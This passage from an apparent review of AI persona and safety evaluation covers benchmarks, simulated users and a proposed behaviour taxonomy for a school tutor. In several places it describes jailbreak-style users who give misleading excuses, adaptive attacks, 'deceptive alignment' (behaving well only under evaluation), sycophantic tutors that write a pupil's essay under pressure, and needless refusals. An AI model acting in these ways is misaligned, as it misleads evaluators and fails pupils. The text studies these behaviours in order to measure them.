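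Benchmarks also differ in what they score. *DREAM* (2026) uses four categories from an earlier benchmark, CoSER: storyline consistency, anthropomorphism, character fidelity and storyline quality. Only character fidelity directly measures how well the model keeps to its persona. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces 300 character cards, mostly for original characters, with some famous ones for comparison. It scores single replies, rates the whole conversation for qualities such as a stable persona and a developing plot, and estimates how much a particular user would enjoy the conversation.

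Zhu and colleagues also average the three scores and convert the result to a scale of 100, but they offer this overall figure only as a summary. A model that scores 4.5, 3 and 3 out of 5 gets 70, the same as a model that scores 3.5 on each. "Role-play quality" therefore means something different in the two benchmarks, and a school cannot tell from either figure whether a model playing its strict examiner stayed strict.

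They object to older benchmarks mainly because these make every model continue the same prepared conversation. They rewrote the character's side of five real conversations to be better or worse and had four models continue them. The better versions raised the models' scores by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered them by 0.13. These shifts are large enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores, so the tutor should write its own side of the conversation from the first message.

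A fixed rubric can also force raters to score a trait when the conversation contains no evidence of it, a problem *TRACE Bench* (2026) calls "evaluation blindness". For example, a ten-minute conversation about fractions may show nothing about the tutor's years in Leeds. Raters need a "no evidence" option, and the evaluator should report how often they use it.

### More of a trait, or a set amount?

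A teacher might ask for a blunter tutor, or for a tutor with a bluntness of 70 out of 100. The second request is much harder to meet. Suppose a tutor is set to an agreeableness of 20, 50 and 80, and it scores 60, 70 and 80 on a questionnaire. The scores rise linearly with the settings, so the correlation is 1. But the typical error (the root mean square) is 26 points, and the setting of 20 produced a fairly agreeable tutor.

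*FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026) measures both. Its system turns five target numbers into a learned signal placed before the text, then trains the model to sound more natural. The results below compare this system with the simple method of writing the numbers into the prompt, both on Llama 3 8B.

| Measure | Numbers in the prompt | FATE-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between setting and questionnaire score | .93 | .99 |
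| Typical error, out of 100 | 20.7 | 10.5 |
| People pick the speaker with more of the trait | 73.3% | 78.7% |
| Naturalness, rated by people out of 100 | 74.4 | 67.8 |

Always answering 50 would give an error of about 29, so the plain prompt gets the direction right but the amount mostly wrong. FATE-5 halves the error, but its training included questionnaire items with answers calculated from the target. Some of its accuracy may therefore be skill at filling in questionnaires, even though the final test used different ones.

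The advantage shrinks in conversation. The 5.4-point gap in people's choices rests on roughly 200 ratings per method and could easily be chance. People also compared only two speakers, so nobody has shown that a setting of 70 looks like 70 to a reader. Until someone does, a developer should offer teachers "more" and "less" rather than a numbered dial.

### Does the persona change what the model can do?

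In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters high and low levels of each Big Five trait and tested them on six benchmarks. They set the trait levels by changing the activity of neurons linked to each trait, with no persona in the prompt. The design was paired, so every model answered the same questions with and without the change, at temperature 0.

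Across four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten personality settings raised scores on an instruction-following test by 10.9 to 15.1 points. All ten lowered scores on a set of reasoning problems, and low extraversion lowered them by 39.5 points. The gap between the high and low settings of a trait averaged about 12 points for openness and extraversion and 4 for neuroticism. At 14 billion parameters, the effects on reasoning nearly disappeared.

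Personality probably doesn't explain all of this. If high and low extraversion both improve instruction-following, the cause is probably something the two changes share. The four models normally solved about 62% of the reasoning problems, so low extraversion left them with roughly 22%, which looks more like damage to the models than introversion. Making equally strong changes to unrelated neurons would help to show whether personality is the cause. Chen and colleagues also report that the effects matched the direction found in people in 14 of 19 comparisons, but guessing would give nine or ten, and the comparisons aren't independent.

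The paired design applies to a persona written in a prompt, although none of these figures do. Suppose the tutor answers 500 sums correctly 80% of the time without the examiner persona and 76% with it. Treated as two separate samples, the drop is about 1.5 standard errors and could be chance. Without writing any extra questions, the school can match the answers sum by sum. If it finds 40 sums that the tutor got wrong only with the persona and 20 that it got wrong only without it, the difference of 20, divided by √(40 + 20), is about 2.6 standard errors, so the persona probably makes the tutor less accurate.

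## Using personas to simulate the people a model talks to

A plain factual answer to the question of how long a person can go without food is fine for a pupil doing biology homework, but it could harm a pupil with an eating disorder. A school that tests its AI tutor with only one kind of pupil will miss such differences, so evaluators also write personas for simulated users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the ranking of models in simulated conversations changed with the simulated user's age.

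### Types or profiles, scripts or actors

A user persona can be a broad type, such as "vulnerable user", or a detailed profile, such as a 14-year-old with two brothers and a maths test on Friday. With only three types, an evaluation can run plenty of conversations for each, but pupils of the same type may talk to the tutor in very different ways. Detailed profiles capture more of that variety, but each gets too few conversations to estimate its failure rate. A reasonable compromise is to write many profiles for each type and report the results by type.

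The evaluator also has to decide whether the user can react to the tutor's replies. With fixed prompts, every tutor receives the same words, which makes comparisons inexpensive and fair. A simulated user can argue when the tutor refuses or become more upset, so it can reveal faults that take several turns to appear. But each tutor then faces a slightly different test, and the test changes whenever the evaluator updates the model that plays the user.

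Finally, the evaluator can invent users to cover the cases that worry the school, or sample them so that each kind is as common in the test as among real pupils. Suppose a tutor fails in 1% of conversations with typical pupils, 4% with malicious ones and 25% with vulnerable ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 10%. If 95% of real pupils are typical, 3% malicious and 2% vulnerable, the rate they experience is about 1.6%. The school should publish the rate for each kind of pupil, because the 10% figure exaggerates how often the tutor fails and the 1.6% figure doesn't show which pupils are at risk.

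### Three kinds of user in the first MLCommons benchmark

The nearest thing to an industry standard comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, presented a trial version with three personas, all of them adults writing in English:

- A typical user means no harm but may still ask about a dangerous subject.
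- A malicious user wants to hurt others but knows little about how to do it or how to get around a model's safeguards.
- A vulnerable user is at risk of suicide or self-harm, the only kind of vulnerability in the test.

Vidgen and colleagues call these labels contested. Few people are only malicious or only vulnerable, and a writer's intent isn't always clear from the message.

To produce the prompts, experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, each naming an activity or opinion for one persona and one hazard, such as violent crime. They inserted the fragments into templates for 13 kinds of interaction, including asking for advice, announcing a plan and seeking approval. All three personas shared these interaction types, so their prompts differed almost only in subject matter.

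The team also left out questions whose danger depends on who is asking. For example, "What games do 15 year old boys like?" could come from a parent buying a present or from a predator. Excluding these questions made the responses easier to judge, but it means the benchmark can't test whether a model treats the same question differently when it knows more about the user. Testing that requires revealing something about the user earlier in the conversation.

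Of the 43,090 prompts, 5,040 used the typical user persona, 36,960 the malicious user persona and 1,090 the vulnerable user persona. This imbalance affects the scores, because the benchmark calculated one failure rate per hazard across all personas. The suicide and self-harm test had 720 prompts from typical users and 1,090 from vulnerable users, so a system that failed on 10% of the vulnerable users' prompts and none of the others would have a failure rate of 6%. In the hate test, 97% of the prompts came from malicious users, so a system that failed on 10% of those and none of the others would have a failure rate of 9.7%.

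The automatic judge, LlamaGuard, flagged 4.8% of all responses as unsafe. People checked a sample and found that 54% of the flagged responses were unsafe, as were 13% of those it had passed. Applying these rates to all the responses gives an estimated true rate of about 15%. This estimate is rough because the sample was balanced across systems and hazards rather than random. Vidgen and colleagues warned readers not to use this version to assess safety.

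### What AILuminate kept and changed

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the trial's developers had identified problems that could give people a false sense of safety. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which more than 100 researchers and engineers worked on.

| | Version 0.5 | AILuminate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User personas | Typical, malicious, vulnerable | Naive, knowledgeable |
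| Main difference between them | Intentions and risk | Understanding of AI safeguards |
| Hazards tested | 7 | 12 |
| Prompts | 43,090, built from templates | 12,000 for official tests and 12,000 for practice, from three suppliers |
| Share for each persona | 11.7%, 85.8%, 2.5% | About half each |
| Length of conversation | One message and one reply | One message and one reply |
| Judge | LlamaGuard | A group of models, with some human checks |

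AILuminate uses two personas, both of them malicious or vulnerable people. The naive user asks outright for something hazardous, while the knowledgeable user adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Unlike the previous version of the benchmark, AILuminate doesn't separate malicious users from vulnerable ones or include a typical user.

Harmless prompts from typical users could have shown whether a system refuses reasonable requests, but the trial team lacked the resources to check this. A tutor that refused all questions about the Second World War would therefore lose no marks. MLCommons accepts that a system could avoid every hazard while producing nothing useful, but believes such a system would be an outlier.

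*Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*, by the data supplier Toloka, describes rewording a question to fit three personas: an everyday user with safe intentions, an inexperienced user who intends harm, and a skilled user trying to defeat the safeguards. These don't match the two personas in the published benchmark, so even people working on the same project can mean different things by a user type.

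The persona can also affect the verdict, so the same reply can be acceptable for one user and a violation for another. Under the assessment standard, which sets the rules for writing prompts and judging replies, a model may give general, widely available information unless the user shows malicious intent. Giving less common knowledge that would enable harm is a violation whoever asks. When a case is truly ambiguous, annotators usually assume good intentions.

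A system's grade depends on how its share of violating replies compares with that of a reference based on the two safest small open models tested. A system earns "Good" if its share is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's. "Excellent" requires a share of 0.1% or less, which allows at most one violation for a single hazard with 1,000 prompts.

Version 1.0 doesn't grade each persona separately, though Ghosh and colleagues suggest adding such grades. Suppose the reference fails on 2% of prompts. A tutor that fails on 2% of each persona's prompts gets "Good", and so does one that fails on none of the naive users' prompts and 4% of the knowledgeable users'. A school whose pupils rarely try to trick the tutor would prefer the second, but it can't use the grade to tell them apart.

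Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover long conversations or real users' messages, and that its guidelines follow American cultural norms. They particularly stress that it leaves out expert attackers, who adapt their prompts to the model's replies. In a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, adapting prompts this way raised the success rate of attacks from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

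The school should also be careful about applying a chatbot's grade to its tutor, because a good grade for the underlying chatbot, though encouraging, isn't evidence about how the tutor treats a 12-year-old. MLCommons counts a system as a different one after any change that affects its replies, including a new system prompt. Vidgen and colleagues had already warned that results for an adult using a general assistant don't automatically extend to education.

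By June 2026, MLCommons was describing AILuminate as a family of benchmarks. The safety test still used one message and one reply, with published results in English and French. MLCommons listed Chinese as available in one place and still in development in another. A draft jailbreak benchmark measures how much a system's safety falls when users deliberately attack its safeguards, which partly fills the gap left by the missing expert. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* also describes work on tests for agents.

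### Do simulated people match their labels?

When a model invents the simulated users, the evaluator needs to check that they have the intended traits. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) started from 826 sets of answers to a short Eysenck questionnaire, which has six yes-or-no questions each on extraversion, neuroticism and psychoticism (which covers aggression and antisocial behaviour). Five models turned each set of answers into a description of a person, then answered the same questionnaire and a Big Five inventory as that person.

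| Trait | Alpha in the original answers | Alpha in the five generated populations | Correlation with the Big Five inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .98 | .95 to 1.00 | .94 to .99 with extraversion |
| Neuroticism | .91 | .87 to .94 | .70 to .93 with neuroticism |
| Psychoticism | .57 | .39 to .64 | −.05 to .44 with agreeableness |

The results were good for extraversion and neuroticism, but not for psychoticism. Psychoticism should correlate negatively with agreeableness, but the correlation was near zero in four models and clearly positive in Llama 3.2 3B. Part of the problem is the questionnaire, whose psychoticism scale is also unreliable in people.

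The high alphas are less reassuring than they look. The descriptions often repeated the questionnaire almost word for word, so a model could read the answers back. GPT-4o's extraversion scores also averaged 2.16 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 2.85, which is possible only if at least 95% of the simulated people scored exactly 0 (completely introverted) or 6 (completely extraverted). Most real people fall somewhere in between. The original answers were nearly as polarised because they also came from GPT-4o, not from people.

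The models added demographic details to the traits. Llama 3.2 3B made every persona a white, heterosexual man, while GPT-3.5 made 91% of its personas women. No model produced any Muslim or Jewish personas. When Amidei and colleagues raised every psychoticism score to the maximum, the share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no research linking psychoticism to gender identity and warn that the models may be reproducing a harmful stereotype.

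If a school asks a model to generate aggressive pupils for testing a tutor and gets mostly non-binary ones, it can't tell whether the tutor is responding to the pupils' aggression or their gender. The school should set the demographic details separately and use the same mix for aggressive and gentle pupils. The aggressive pupils may also be milder than intended. With psychoticism set to 6, the generated people scored between 2.75 and 5.51 on average, depending on the model.

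Basing simulated users on real people avoids some of these problems but creates another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people, had the models fill in a 60-item Big Five inventory as each person, and compared the results with the people's own scores.

GPT-4's openness scores were off by 0.50 points on average on the five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for random draws from a population distribution. But Gemma and Llama 3.1 were off by only 0.47 without reading any posts, so beating the random draws does not show that GPT-4 succeeded. Most people in the sample were very open, so a model that assumes high openness will usually be close. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the sample, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter.

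Posts did help in some cases. They cut Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 when it answered the whole questionnaire at once. But longer texts didn't reliably improve the results, and the models generally did worse with people at the extremes of a trait, who may be the pupils a safety test most needs to include. When given the real trait scores instead of posts, GPT-4 followed them well for extraversion and neuroticism, which suggests that evaluators should state important traits explicitly.

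Both studies used older models, and newer ones may do better. Both also relied on questionnaires, and a simulated pupil who answers a questionnaire as a real pupil would may still not talk like one. The school can check this by comparing simulated conversations with anonymised ones from pupils who have agreed to take part. Teachers who don't know which pupils are real would count how often each one pushes back, gives up or accepts a wrong answer. If real pupils accept wrong answers in 60% of cases and simulated ones in 20%, the test will make the tutor look safer than it is.

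Privacy makes real conversations with vulnerable users hard to obtain, so expert review is a better option for this group. MLCommons had a Stanford psychiatry group develop a method that grades prompts by the level of suicidal thinking they show. The method treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, and MLCommons plans to include it in a later release.

### How many conversations each kind of user needs

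Suppose the school wants to cover three user types, four age bands and five languages. That makes 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations, so 600 conversations allow ten for each. If the tutor fails in one of the ten conversations with vulnerable 11-year-olds writing in Polish, the measured failure rate for that combination is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%.

Chance alone would also produce large differences between cells. If the tutor's true failure rate were 10% everywhere, about 21 of the 60 cells would show no failures, because 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and about four would show a rate of 30% or more. A school that looked only for the worst cells would find some even if the tutor treated every group equally well.

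The totals are much more reliable. Each user type has 200 conversations, each age band 150 and each language 120, so a rate of 10% has a standard error of between 2 and 3 points. The school can report these totals, but a fault that appears in only one combination might not show up in them. To estimate every cell to within five points, the school would need about 138 conversations per cell, or 8,300 in all.

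The school can get by with fewer conversations if it chooses a few important cells before the test and gives them a larger share. It could use half of its conversations to hold 100 in each of three cells, and spread the other 300 across the rest. It should use many different pupils within each cell, since 100 conversations with the same simulated pupil mostly measure how the tutor treats that pupil. It also has to weight the cells when it calculates the totals, or the three it tested most heavily will dominate the results.

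## Choosing a common taxonomy and reporting results against it

Suppose a second school tests the same tutor. The two schools can pool their conversations only if they mean the same thing by "overpraise" and "vulnerable pupil". A common taxonomy would give them shared definitions, and each could use the other's results for products it had no time to test. But a badly defined category would mislead every school that adopted it, so it's worth checking the candidate taxonomies before choosing one.

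### What the categories have to do

A shared category should describe behaviour that a rater can see. Two teachers can check whether an AI tutor praises an essay far more than its mark justifies, but they can only guess whether the tutor "wants to please".

The category should also distinguish between models. If every tutor gets nearly the same score, the comparison doesn't help a buyer choose between them, although a fault that all tutors share may still be worth listing.

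Scores should mean the same thing in every language and for every version of a product. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, and *ActTraitBench* (2026) lists the lack of it as a basic flaw in giving human questionnaires to models. Without it, a school whose AI tutor scores worse for flattery in Polish than in English can't tell whether the tutor flatters Polish pupils more or the Polish test is easier to fail.

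A category should also predict something that matters outside the test, such as whether pupils revise their essays. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because someone has to track what the pupils do as well as what the tutor does.

A category can meet some of these requirements and fail others. A program can count exclamation marks in any language, and tutors probably differ a lot in how many they use, but no school would choose a tutor on that basis. Whether a tutor supports independent thinking matters far more, but experts often disagree about whether a particular reply does this.

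### Catalogues of malfunctions

One way to organise faults is to model the categories on psychiatrists' diagnostic manuals. Watson and Hessami (2025), in *Psychopathia Machinalis*, describe 32 disorders of AI systems on seven axes, from failures of knowledge to corrupted values. They stress that the psychiatric terms are analogies and don't imply that a machine suffers. An AI tutor that puts a pupil's feelings before the facts would have "Parasitic Hyperempathy".

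Twelve of the researchers' colleagues tested the categories by diagnosing 20 incidents, choosing among three disorders for each. On average, a colleague picked the group's most common answer 83.8% of the time. Agreement between two self-described experts had a kappa of .70.

The task was easier than it appears from these figures. Twelve people guessing at random among three options would match their group's most common answer about 48% of the time. Some descriptions also gave the answer away. In one, researchers had concluded that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the three options was explained as "Lies about its own reasoning process". At least two incidents were ordinary software faults: a caching error that exposed ChatGPT users' chat titles, and trading code that cost Knight Capital $440 million. Watson and Hessami exclude simple bugs from their definition of a disorder.

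Some taxonomies classify faults by the resulting behaviour, whereas *M-CARE* (2026), a format for case reports on misbehaving models, groups its 20 cases by cause. The paper cites the seventeenth-century doctor Thomas Sydenham, who classified fevers by their timing, although malaria and typhoid can produce the same pattern and need different treatment. Grouping by cause is useful to developers, who would fix a bad system prompt and bad training in different ways. But a school using an AI tutor sees only the tutor's replies, so a shared category should describe the behaviour, with the suspected cause recorded separately.

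*Model Medicine* (2026) lists deceptive alignment as one of its five core syndromes, defining it as behaving well during evaluation while pursuing other goals in use. This definition goes beyond behaviour, and a rater can't determine a model's goals from a transcript. Another syndrome puts mild sycophancy and active deception on a single spectrum, but an evaluator would have to measure the two separately to check that they are linked.

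These catalogues are more useful before a test than after it. A school can check the 32 disorders for faults missing from its definition sheet, then define those faults in its own words.

### Hundreds of small behaviours

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues built ImpactBench from much smaller units: 809 metrics, each covering one behaviour labelled desirable or harmful. A model passes by showing a desirable behaviour or avoiding a harmful one. The metrics come from 26 benchmarks, some of them new submissions from outside experts. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics and researchers reviewed them.

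For each of the 809 metrics, a model wrote three situations, each adapted for a teenager and an adult. Another model played the user for up to six turns, with planned moves such as mentioning a deadline or rejecting the first answer. Ten models were tested on both versions of every situation, giving 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations. A judge model decided whether the behaviour being measured had occurred, without being told whether it counted as good or bad.

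The models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided harmful ones in 53.1%. They differed most in avoiding harmful behaviours, with pass rates from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A school should look first at learning and skill development, which had the lowest pass rates of the 14 subareas, at 45.9% for showing desirable behaviours and 16.3% for avoiding harmful ones. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 asked for a student's ideas, then gave in to pressure and wrote the whole essay. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* warns that these scores come from a stress test and don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

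The ranking depends on how the behaviours are weighted. The table gives the share of conversations in which the top five models avoided harmful behaviour.

| Model | Every conversation counts equally | Every benchmark counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4 (1st) | 63.3 (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3 (2nd) | 58.5 (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3 (3rd) | 58.6 (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6 (4th) | 59.3 (2nd) |
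| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 (5th) | 55.9 (5th) |

Neither column weights harmful behaviours by how much they matter to a school. Two benchmarks, a Stanford list of harms and the child-safety test KORA, supply 183 of the 349 harmful behaviours, so they account for more than half of the first column. In the second column, a benchmark with a single harmful behaviour counts as much as the Stanford list, which has 109.

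MIT Media Lab says the platform imposes no single weighting, but its one-page "nutrition label" gives GPT-5.6 Luna an overall B− (0.71) and Claude Sonnet 5 a C+ (0.69). Those figures match an average over all conversations. Weighting every benchmark equally and averaging the two pass rates gives both models 65.4. An overall score can also obscure opposite results. On desirable financial behaviours, the models' ranking was roughly the reverse of their ranking on the other benchmarks (a correlation of −.57).

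The evidence for the judge's reliability is weaker than the overall kappa of .667 suggests. Nineteen outside experts reviewed only 18 of the 809 metrics. For four of those metrics, several experts rated the same conversations, and their agreement ranged from .121 to .538 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but allows for more than two raters. Agreement was lowest on whether a model helps a learner step by step, which is close to what a school most wants to know. If experts disagree that much, a judge that matches their majority may only be matching the view of one group of experts.

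The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test. It rated its own conversations and those of GPT-5.6 Terra, and these two models had the highest pass rates when every conversation counted equally. Those rates may be deserved, but to check, researchers would have to compare the judge's errors on OpenAI's models with its errors on the others.

### Shared tools for questionnaires

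Evaluators can also share the software that runs a questionnaire. The *Personality* package in Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's open library of tests, gives models the 44-item Big Five Inventory or the 8,000 TRAIT scenarios, with or without an assigned persona.

Two of its default settings can mislead. The main score is the share of answers in the right format, so a model that follows the format instructions gets 100% whatever it answers. A separate metric, trait_ratio, gives the trait scores. The TRAIT answer options also stay in a fixed order unless the evaluator turns on shuffling, an option the developers enabled in April 2026.

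The package's documentation compares its output with published TRAIT results for three older models, using 1,600 of the questions. For each model, the traits ranked in the same order as in the published results, with correlations of at least .99. But such correlations are easy to reach when every model scores above 80% on conscientiousness and below 10% on psychopathy. Comparisons between models were less consistent. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4 on neuroticism in the published results (36.4% against 24.4%) but lower in the package (25.6% against 27.8%). The published figures average three prompt templates, which may explain the difference. Two schools that want comparable scores should therefore agree on the package version and settings as well as the questionnaire.

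Xiong's (2025) NeurIPS workshop review, *Psychometrically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Personas*, recommends combining validated survey constructs with behavioural tasks and measurements of a model's internal activity. This makes sense because the methods tend to fail for different reasons. An evaluator should still decide in advance which result counts if the results conflict. For a school's AI tutor, it should be the behavioural result, since pupils see the tutor's replies but not its questionnaire answers.

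### The candidates side by side

| Candidate | Can a rater observe it? | Does it separate models? | Does it hold across languages and versions? | Does it predict something that matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human inventories | No, the model describes itself | Barely, with 3% of the variance between models | Scores shift with language, and differently for each model | Rarely, unless a prompt sets the trait |
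| Factors specific to language models | Partly, since items describe actions but the model rates itself | Yes, though response bias may explain some of it | One of the five factors depended heavily on one developer's models | Self-ratings had almost no link with people's ratings of behaviour |
| Rated behaviours | Yes, if the rubric is clear | Yes, especially on harmful behaviours | Little evidence beyond English | They measure conduct directly, but effects on users need separate study |
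| User types | Yes, if raters check the simulated users | Indirectly, by showing which users each model fails | MLCommons changed its types between versions | Yes, if simulated users act like real ones |
| Catalogues of malfunctions | Some entries | No evidence yet | No evidence yet | No evidence yet |

Rated behaviours are the best basis for a common taxonomy, mainly because evaluators can settle a disputed score by rereading the conversation. The taxonomy should also include user types as test conditions, so that a result is reported as, for example, "overpraise with upset pupils". The other three are better as aids. Evaluators can use an inventory to check whether a prompt changed a model's self-description, and use the factors and catalogues to look for missing categories.

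### What standards for human tests require

Psychologists have shared testing standards for decades without agreeing on a single list of traits. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which set out what evidence a test needs but leave the choice of traits to its developers.

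The 2014 edition applies validity to a particular interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. Anyone who uses a score for a new purpose, such as judging a children's tutor by the grade of its underlying chatbot, has to justify that use.

Besides evidence about test content, internal structure and relations with other measures, the *Standards* call for two kinds that AI evaluators could easily overlook. The first is evidence about how respondents arrive at their answers. A model that copies its earlier answers fails on this count even if its scores look consistent. The second is evidence about the consequences of using the test. For example, if schools start rejecting every AI tutor that praises pupils, they may end up with cold tutors that pupils avoid.

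The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 are general standards for how organisations manage AI risks, and neither defines persona or personality categories. Ye and colleagues report that researchers haven't agreed on even basic settings for psychological tests of models, such as the temperature and the system prompt. They cite a review of 25 studies that often overlooked requirements such as validity, fair translation and keeping test items out of training data. They also describe proposals to record model versions and test dates and to share configuration files, which would take evaluators very little effort.

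Human tests usually come with norms, which show how a score compares with those of a defined group. Ye and colleagues say the right comparison group for models is undefined, because the population of models changes quickly and a prompt can shift a model's profile. The school could avoid this problem by asking ten human tutors to comment on the same essays. If they overpraise 5% of the time, the school can compare the AI tutor's rate of 12% with a baseline that won't change when a new product comes out.

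### Objections to a common taxonomy

An official set of AI personality traits would be premature, as some researchers will say of any common taxonomy. Ye and colleagues describe two attempts to find the values that organise models' answers, which arrived at different structures, and two attempts to find models' basic abilities, which also disagreed. But evaluators can agree on a definition of overpraise now, because it doesn't depend on any theory of how traits fit together, and they can still change their minds about personality later.

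Developers may also train their models on whatever the taxonomy measures. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that they use failures on learning or dependence to improve their models. If a company trains its tutor until it stops overpraising, the school gets what it wanted, provided the change carries over to real lessons. It may not if the company trained on the test essays, and ImpactBench publishes its transcripts. Keeping everything secret would prevent such training but also stop outsiders from checking the test.

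A reasonable compromise is to publish the definitions, the rubric and some example situations, then write new situations for each official test and run both sets. A tutor that passes 95% of the published situations but only 80% of equally hard new ones has probably learned the published set. New situations still won't reveal faults that the taxonomy leaves out, and developers may neglect those faults.

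A common list could also impose one culture's standards on everyone. Psychologists use the term "imposed etic" for applying one culture's concept in another without checking that it means the same there. Teachers in one country may consider "excellent work" ordinary politeness, while teachers in another reserve it for the best essay of the year. The school's definition partly handles this by comparing the tutor's praise with a local teacher's mark. Before pooling results, the two countries should have their teachers rate the same translated replies. If they disagree, each country needs its own rubric and its own column in the report. Local rubrics don't solve the whole problem, because somebody still decides which behaviours go on the list.

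Finally, taxonomies age. Karl and Fischer (2026), in *Don't Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, asked 317 students for words they would use to describe people high or low on each Big Five trait. The 671 most usable words overlapped by just under 20% with 405 words from an adjective list compiled about 40 years earlier. When the researchers used each list to score the students' written self-descriptions, the two sets of scores correlated at only .28 on average.

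The new list correlated better with the students' questionnaire scores in some cases, but not in most. With words for the high end of a trait, the correlation rose from .04 to .18 for conscientiousness and from .06 to .24 for openness. With words for the low end, neither list was clearly better. The new list also had an advantage because the students who supplied its words also wrote the texts, and because it had 143 words for openness, compared with 22 in the old list.

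Karl and Fischer gave the students definitions of the five traits, so the study shows that vocabulary changes, not that the traits are out of date. An AI taxonomy can keep its definition of overpraise for years if somebody regularly updates the examples. A judge whose rubric lists only "outstanding" and "superb" may miss the overpraise when a tutor tells a pupil that the essay "absolutely slaps".

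### A small core with versioned additions

A single fixed list would keep results from 2026 and 2030 comparable, but evaluators couldn't add a fault that appears only when AI tutors start remembering past lessons. They could add it to an open collection such as ImpactBench, but the collection's totals may change whenever someone contributes a benchmark. A small fixed core with optional additions largely avoids both problems.

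The core could start with five behaviours: writing far more than the user needs, endorsing a claim the model rejects when asked neutrally, dropping a correct answer under pressure, praising work more than it deserves, and refusing harmless requests. Length is the most consistent difference between models in the studies so far. The next three come from the school's definition sheet for sycophancy. Needless refusal is included because a tutor could otherwise do well on the sycophancy tests by declining to comment on anything. Schools could add a module on doing pupils' work for them, and companies that make companion chatbots could add one on emotional dependence.

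Evaluators should give each definition a version number and change the number whenever they change the definition. When a definition changes, they can rate the same saved replies under both versions. Suppose the old definition of overpraise flags 14% of a tutor's saved replies and the new one flags 9%. If a later tutor scores 9% under the new definition, it overpraises as often as the old tutor, although a chart that ignored the change in definition would show an improvement.

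Evaluators should add a category to the core only after independent raters agree on it, it has distinguished products in more than one study, and it has been tested in several languages. They should also be able to retire a category that no longer distinguishes products, while keeping the old results.

### A reporting record

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that, of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters*, 21.7% lacked a definition of what they measured and only 16% had undergone any statistical test. A standard record would make such gaps obvious. This example record uses an invented result.

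| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Overpraise in 36 of 300 replies to weak essays (12%, 95% interval 7 to 17%) |
| Definition | Overpraise, version 1.0: a verdict well above the mark a teacher gave the essay; a kind tone alone doesn't count |
| Unit | The finished product, treated as one individual |
| Model version | Tutor A, release 3.2, 9 to 11 November 2026; temperature and reasoning mode as pupils get them |
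| Prompts | The product's own system prompt; ten wordings of "Is my essay ready to hand in?" |
| Language | English, with British pupils aged 12 to 14 |
| Items and keying | 60 weak essays, on which high praise counts; 60 strong essays as a check, on which it doesn't |
| Runs | Five replies to each essay, each in a new conversation |
| Raters | Two teachers, unaware of the product's name; a third for disagreements; no model judge |
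| Reliability | Both flagged 30 replies, one flagged 12 and neither flagged 258; kappa .81 |
| Validity evidence | Three other teachers reviewed the rubric; overpraise in 15 of 100 real conversations, with pupils' consent; no evidence yet on whether pupils revise less |
| Permitted uses | Comparing products on the same essays and rubric; deciding whether teachers must check essay comments. Not for other ages, subjects, languages or releases |

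The interval is wider than it would be for 300 independent replies, because five replies to the same essay tend to be similar. The strong essays show whether the tutor adjusts its praise to the work. If it praised weak and strong essays equally, the school could not use its praise to judge an essay.

The unit row shows whether a study treated the model as one individual, as Jung and colleagues do, or as a population of personas. Ye and colleagues point out that the first approach measures a model's own tendencies and the second measures how well it can play different people.

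For a questionnaire, the keying row should give the number of forward-keyed items, the number of reverse-keyed items, and the mean answer to each kind. If a model is the judge, the report should give the judge's version number and its error rates for every product in the comparison.

Tests with simulated pupils need further rows. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies from leading AI conferences and proposed a six-part checklist covering the task, the population the personas represent, the source of their details, how realistic the personas and conversations are, whether others can repeat the study, and how far the results generalise. Of the studies reviewed, 43% targeted an undifferentiated "general population", 35% discussed whether the personas were representative, and 60% used artificial settings unlike normal use. For example, a researcher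 might tell a model that a person is politically liberal and opposes military expansion, although real users rarely introduce themselves that way.

The checklist doesn't ask whether a simulated user behaved as described, so the school should add that question. The school should also report which model wrote the pupil personas, which played them and which judged the tutor. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (2025), a review of 81 articles, questions how independent an evaluation is when the same technology produces the personas and judges them. A model that does both may approve a simulated pupil that no teacher would recognise.
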